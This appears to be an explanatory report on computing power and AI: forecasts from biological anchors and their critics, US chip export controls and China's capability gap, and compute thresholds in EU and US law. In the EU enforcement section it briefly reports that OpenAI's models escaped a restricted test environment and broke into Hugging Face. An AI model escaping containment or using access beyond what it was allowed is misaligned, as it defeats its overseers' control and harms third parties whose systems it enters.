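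The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal. The last figure treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, which is reasonable because worms vastly outnumber animals with larger brains. The genome anchor is much harder to justify. A genome is a compact set of instructions that has to grow into a brain before anyone can test it, and AI developers don't train models that way.

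Combining the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### One anchor worked through

Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight. She started from the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied by ten, assuming that AI would use computation less efficiently than a brain. The model would do 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person processes in a second, which is about three or four words of text. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it would have 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.

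She estimated from scaling laws that training such a model takes about 10^30 × H FLOP, where H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must work before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A gambler learns the result of a slot machine bet in seconds, while a founder may need ten years to learn whether their choices for a new company were good. The medium horizon runs from 1,000 to a million seconds, or 17 minutes to 12 days. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 30,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours, which gives a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

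Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two years but could never reduce it more than a thousandfold. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The table uses these central values, with American GDP growing 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

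| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

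The lines meet in about 2044. The requirement reaches the thousandfold limit in 2040 and stops falling, so faster algorithmic progress would not have made the lines meet sooner unless Cotra had also raised the limit.

Alexander tried other inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. He cut maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed the fall in hardware prices, sped up algorithmic progress and changed the weights, and the median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He found it unsettling that such rough and varied estimates kept landing near the middle of the century.

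### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his argument as imaginary conversations with Moravec, later forecasters and Open Philanthropy, whose lines he invented. He says the date of AGI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first, but nobody can graph the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin a forecast.

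Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers of that speed, and strong AI with them, by about 2010. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replied that others had already tried to repair Moravec's method by adding up the computation done by evolution, and that their estimate was just as useless.

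He compared the method with forecasting AI from the brain's power consumption. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people overlook this only because they don't know how either produces intelligence.

The history of chess supports him. Deep Blue used far more computing power than the task required, so even a working machine was a poor guide to how much was needed, and a brain is likely to be a worse one.

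Yudkowsky also thought that estimates based on the brain would tend to be too high. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps in a row each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but often not the reverse, so a good design could need fewer operations than the brain. As knowledge accumulates, people also find ways to build a mind with less computation. He expected somebody to have found a quite different method by 2050.

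Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation required would halve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky argued that this cannot represent a new method. He calculated that her rate implied the techniques of 2006 could match anything deep learning had done by 2021 if given about fifty times the compute. That implication is almost certainly false. Even in chess, the old program Rebel, given 200 times the computation, did not win a single game against modern Stockfish.

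He also cited Platt's law, a jibe that people always forecast strong AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to AI Impacts' collection of past forecasts, leaving out dates after 2100, and found that the typical forecast was 25 years ahead. This pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer seems reasonable, but it doesn't show which inputs are wrong.

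### The replies

Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy, replied that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. He also thought many new methods came from having more compute for experiments. If so, a forecast based on compute accounts for most of what changes, including some of the knowledge Yudkowsky said nobody could graph.

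Mark Xu, another commenter, explained that old methods can't catch up because each algorithm keeps improving with more compute only over a certain range, after which the gains are small. New algorithms matter largely because they extend that range. On a small machine, old and new methods perform about equally. This fits the later finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Xu's account also implies that a smooth trend in effective compute can continue through changes of method, provided somebody finds the next method before the current one stops improving.

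That condition is the weak point of Xu's model. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised the objection about old algorithms, noted that the model works only if researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available. She thought that if they did, biological anchors might serve as upper bounds, since people would match the brain by the time they had as much compute as it does.

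Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in similar terms in *“Biological Anchors” Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. This is a fair defence, but only the larger anchors offer an upper bound. The lifetime anchor would be a poor one, because an AI may well learn less efficiently than a child, whose brain evolution has already shaped.

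Alexander found Yudkowsky's arguments about biology and new methods persuasive, but thought they mostly made the date of AI's arrival more uncertain and did little to show that it would be earlier. Past forecasters such as Moravec had expected AI too soon. A new method might also need more compute, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's forecast of physical compute has been very accurate so far. Her central inputs imply that the largest affordable training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest that Epoch AI lists for that year, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

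Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares her assumptions with data from Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 analysis by John Crox. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Over five years, that is a 240-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Because of this and smaller underestimates, her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold.

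The mistake came from relying on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that nobody has built. Later work suggested that she should have shortened it instead, because by 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while the hardest tasks still had plenty left. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

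Estimates of the true rate vary, but even twofold a year would be much faster than she assumed.

The critic Nostalgebraist noticed the problem early. He argued that the report looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, chiefly continued improvement in chips, and noted in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research added that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, and that this made the final probability distribution too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now use as central estimates.

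In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research and got 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

That date is still a forecast, so it can't confirm the anchors. Alexander argues that they have held up, since the medium horizon, hours to days of work, seems about right. He cites METR, a research group that measures the length of task models complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put one model at 16 hours or more. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model must work in training before it gets useful feedback, which is different from the length of task the finished model can do. A model might learn to do long tasks by training mostly on short ones, in which case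 Cotra's requirement would be too high.

Yudkowsky's prediction of a different method hasn't come true either. He might point to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but these are still large neural networks that improve with compute. He argued more broadly that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning would work sooner than she thought or because researchers would replace it. Alexander thinks deep learning is working sooner than she thought.

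### How forecasters use compute now

Newer forecasts mostly keep Cotra's account of how much computing power will be available and replace her account of how much AI will need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates what AI systems can do instead of comparing them with a brain. Kokotajlo once put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. The group has guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the METR horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would grow to a working month, about ten times as long, in 13 to 15 months.

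Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete avoids Yudkowsky's objection to forecasts based on biology, but the forecaster has to guess which task length matters. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate effective compute without choosing a target. They say tenfold yearly growth might continue until at least the end of this decade, which would make effective compute about a thousand times what it is today. They do not claim to know how capable AI would then be. Progress would be steady if each step in capability takes exponentially more compute, and explosive if capability grows in proportion to compute.

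The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One reason to agree is that developers got large gains from reinforcement learning while it used a small share of training compute, so they could increase that share's compute tenfold at little cost. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

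### Power, memory and money

Compute also can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. The table projects the largest training run, starting with Grok 4 in mid-2025 and ending in mid-2030. It assumes a 90-day run with chips averaging a third of their peak speed, and it counts chips in units of the H100, which draws about 700 watts. It also assumes that price and energy use per FLOP both improve 1.5-fold a year, with price starting from today's best chips and energy use from the H100.

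| Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 | H100 equivalents | Power for the chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 million | 0.6 GW | $9 billion |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^29 | 47 million | 4 GW | $70 billion |
| 4-fold | 5 × 10^29 | 200 million | 18 GW | $300 billion |
| 5-fold | 1.6 × 10^30 | 600 million | 55 GW | $900 billion |

The largest AI data centre today has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Threefold growth looks achievable for a few very rich companies. Fivefold growth, the recent pace, would require more than a tenth of average American electricity use for a single training run, and would cost three times the 1% of GDP that Cotra thought anyone would spend. A developer could spread the run over several sites or let it last longer, but these estimates leave out cooling, buildings, and the chips needed for experiments and customers.

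Electricity is probably the slowest of these limits to ease, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. Memory is already scarce, and its price has risen sharply. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory, and without it they sit idle until data arrives. Higher prices should lead companies to build new factories, but these also take years.

Money is the firmest limit on the trend as a whole. If AI chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's figure of $196 billion for 2025, they would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current annual US output. Spending growth must therefore slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

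If growth in training compute slows, the effect on the forecast depends on how quickly algorithms improve. After adjusting for five years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 250,000 times as much.

| What happens after mid-2025 | Growth in effective compute per year | Anchor reached |
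|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 10.7-fold | Late 2030 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | Late 2033 |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms improve at Cotra's original 30% a year | 1.95-fold | 2044 |

If the anchor is ten times too low, the date comes only a year later in the top row but more than three years later in the bottom row, so the errors Yudkowsky worried about matter most if compute growth slows. The bottom row is also the more likely outcome of a long slowdown if many algorithmic gains depend on having more compute to use them on, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

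## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, a country with many skilled researchers and companies willing to pay for hardware. If computing power is the limiting input to AI, Chinese models should have fallen behind. The controls are a messy test of this idea, because Washington kept changing the rules and Chinese companies found ways around them. But they are a rare case of a government deliberately restricting one input to AI while leaving the others mostly alone.

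### Why a government can withhold chips

A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Algorithms and data are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Officials can also count chips and look up their speeds, but there is no good measure of a researcher's talent.

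Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access can't soon replace them.

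Remote access weakens export controls on AI chips, because a developer can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia, for instance, without importing any hardware.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. The H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

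| Date | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more | Nvidia replaced the A100 and H100 in China with the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test and limited TPP and TPP per square millimetre | Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 |
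| December 2024 | Restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lost a part they needed |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences required worldwide | Officials announced in May that they would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 because of its memory and link speeds | Sales stopped until the government relented in July |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | The H200 became eligible |
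| November 2026 | Required licences for chips going to data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese developers began to lose access abroad |

The limits changed because each one missed a way for chips to remain useful for AI. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100, and the main difference was that it exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. That slows training, in which thousands of chips constantly share results, but careful programming can make up for much of the loss. The density limit of 2023 was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each fell below the TPP line. The H20 met that limit but had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models.

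The H200 decision, which President Trump announced in December 2025, reversed the direction of policy. The chip has more than three times the TPP that the 2023 rule allowed and nearly seven times that of the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the January rule. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Eligible chips also faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

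In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and Nvidia then stopped shipping them. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so part of the 2026 shortage was its own choice rather than an effect of American policy.

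The November rule targeted the renting of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Running at a third of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The rule also covers chips already installed if their data centre later starts to serve such customers. According to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, leading Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad, although Washington never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to them.

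### What DeepSeek's numbers mean

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Investors took the models as evidence that good AI might need far fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

The company's technical report says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives

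6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which agrees with the 3.4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI lists. GPT-4 took about six times as much in 2023.

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million, and many news reports gave this as the cost of building the model. DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the machines. At the H100's price of about $26,000, the 2,048 chips would cost about $53 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker ones made for China. If so, V3's final run used about 4% of them, and the size of that run is a poor guide to how much computing power the company had.

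The methods in V3 suited the chips DeepSeek had. The model's mixture-of-experts design uses only a small part of the network for each token, which reduces computation. A compressed form of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to earlier ones, saves memory. Training mostly used 8-bit numbers, which leave chips half as much data to store and move as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication, which partly made up for the chip's slower links.

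Scarcity probably encouraged this work, but it wasn't the only cause. Google had used mixtures of experts before the controls, and every company that serves models to customers wants them to be cheaper to run. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this gap to model design and training and half to data, which suggests that Chinese companies were then behind in methods as well as chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who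 then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American companies had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute and could use much of it for research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

A lack of chips is a more flattering explanation than a lack of ideas, so these statements should be discounted somewhat. But they are consistent with *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* by Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI and thinks Washington exaggerates China's strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but she argues that it can't use the extra power for AI without more chips and memory.

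DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and released V4.1 Flash in September. It has also been moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, which requires rewriting software built for Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The rewriting takes up engineers' time, a burden of the controls that FLOP counts don't include.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's capability index puts many tests on one scale, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did. On this index, an American model has led continuously since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

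The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a similar method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, with performance similar to GPT-5's. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about two months behind.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
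| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, unpublished set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 nearly matches the American models on published tests but falls far short on the two tests whose questions developers could not easily have trained on. This is partly because scores on the easier tests are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. But V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the maximum, and trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points there, compared with 34 on PortBench.

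There is a similar gap in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web code, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, though K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), the British institute had also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had closed some of the cyber gap in 2026.

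Other measures make the gap look much smaller or larger.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American frontier, Epoch's index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
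| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives two very different answers for one model, K3, depending on the index used. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, on which K3 is strong, while Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is. K3's figure on Epoch's index is also scaling01's own preliminary calculation. Bloomberg's 3% gap, reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, comes from scores of 81.1 and 83.4. On those scores, DeepSeek lost about 14% more points than the higher-scoring model. A percentage gap like this can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores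 rise.

K3's ranking also depends on the date. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models.

### What the gap says about computing power

China's steady lag of about seven months could mean that the controls stopped it from catching up or that they made no difference. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't show whether the gap was smaller before.

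The lag also looks short beside the difference in compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
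| Qwen3 235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a frontier model seven months later with about half its compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to Grok 4 four months later with less than a hundredth of its compute, so something besides this yearly efficiency gain must have contributed.

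One possible explanation is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, credits their skill at fitting models to the hardware they can get. Alibaba's Qwen model supports this view, because it scored well above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with about the same compute. But OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it gave away, so the result is weak evidence of how the two countries' methods compare. It is also hard to say how much of the Chinese developers' skill came from the export controls.

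The other candidate is distillation. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny this. Distillation would help explain why V4 does better on published tests than on unpublished ones, but so would training aimed directly at the published tests. If the agencies are right, part of the Chinese models' ability came from calculations on American chips, and the measured gap understates what a country could lose if it had to rely on its own computing power.

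Chinese and American laboratories also differ in staff and pay. Qian writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. The chip shortage partly causes these differences, since she also thinks researchers avoid places where they can't run experiments. scaling01 suggests that American companies held back their strongest models in 2026 and that longer safety testing may delay releases by a month, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger than the gap between released ones.

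The timing of the chip shortage gives some support to the view that controls work slowly. Chinese companies trained on chips they had bought legally before each rule, then rented others abroad, so the shortage built up late. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed releases after losing access to rented chips in late 2026, though the delay may have had other causes. Tom's Hardware also gives a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months.

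Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful would be each developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments and for serving customers. Outside researchers could also train models with published Chinese and American methods on the same chips and text, to compare the methods' efficiency without distillation. Testing models from before October 2022 on today's benchmarks would supply the missing baseline.

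Two changes in late 2026 may also help separate the effect of chip controls from that of distillation, although they came close together. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Companies that train on their own chips in China should be affected mainly by the first change, while those that rent chips abroad should be affected by both. If the renters fall further behind over the next year and the others don't, the cause is probably chips. If both groups fall behind by about the same amount, distillation is the more likely cause.

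## Training-compute thresholds in law

Besides using export controls to limit who can buy chips, governments use compute within their own borders to decide which AI models need a regulator's attention. Testing would be a better way to find dangerous models, but good tests are expensive and most require a finished model. Compute is a cruder measure that is available much earlier.

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A threshold is also hard to evade, because with the same methods, a smaller run produces a weaker model. At 2024 rental prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most universities and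 small companies.

The argument depends on a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that each correlation is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", so they want to use it only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before they assess a site in full.

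### The European Union's two lines

The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower one at 10^23. A model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The 10^23 threshold is only indicative, and a chess program that took 10^24 FLOP to train would not count.

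The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning that its failure or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

To count compute from hardware, the Commission multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the run uses. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and uses a third of their peak speed. This gives

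10,000 × 7,776,000 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 1/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run passes 10^25 after about 35 days, but the developer's duties start sooner. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Reaching 10^26 in the same 90 days would take about 39,000 chips.

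A developer can estimate its training compute with any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.2 × 10^25 and still have complied with the guidelines. Unlike American export rules, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

### What goes into the total

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes pre-training, later stages of training, and any compute a model uses to generate training examples for private use. If the model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This rule now works better than Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, because the later stages have come to use so much compute.

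Developers can leave evaluations and failed experiments out of their training-compute totals and, in distillation, the compute used to train the larger model from which a smaller one learns. The last exclusion matters most. If distillation worked as well today as it did for DistilBERT, a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model, keep it in-house and sell a nearly as good version that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The compute the larger model used to generate private training examples would count, but might not be enough to reach the threshold.

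According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model just above the systemic-risk line, a third is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3, so few companies are likely to exceed it.

### Contesting or changing the figure

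A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting test results. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards does not help, because safeguards do not remove the model's abilities.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The developer of a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model could point out in late 2026 that Grok 4 used more than 30 times as much training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

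The European Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. It has not done so. The threshold is still 10^25 in the Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but left these powers in place.

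The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

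The Act also generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release, a gap that changing the compute threshold would not close. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Because of the exemption, it was unclear whether the Commission could act. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they have had and how they responded.

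### The American lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about five times what GPT-4 had used. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States then adopted the same threshold and added criteria based on company size.

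| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | Generates text, speech, images or video | Since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest it | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10^26 | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| California | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since January 2026 |
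| New York | 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | From January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law that also uses both compute and revenue as criteria. These laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

Heim and Koessler foresaw that, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold would gradually reach smaller organisations. The revenue test addresses this by keeping the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and escape those duties.

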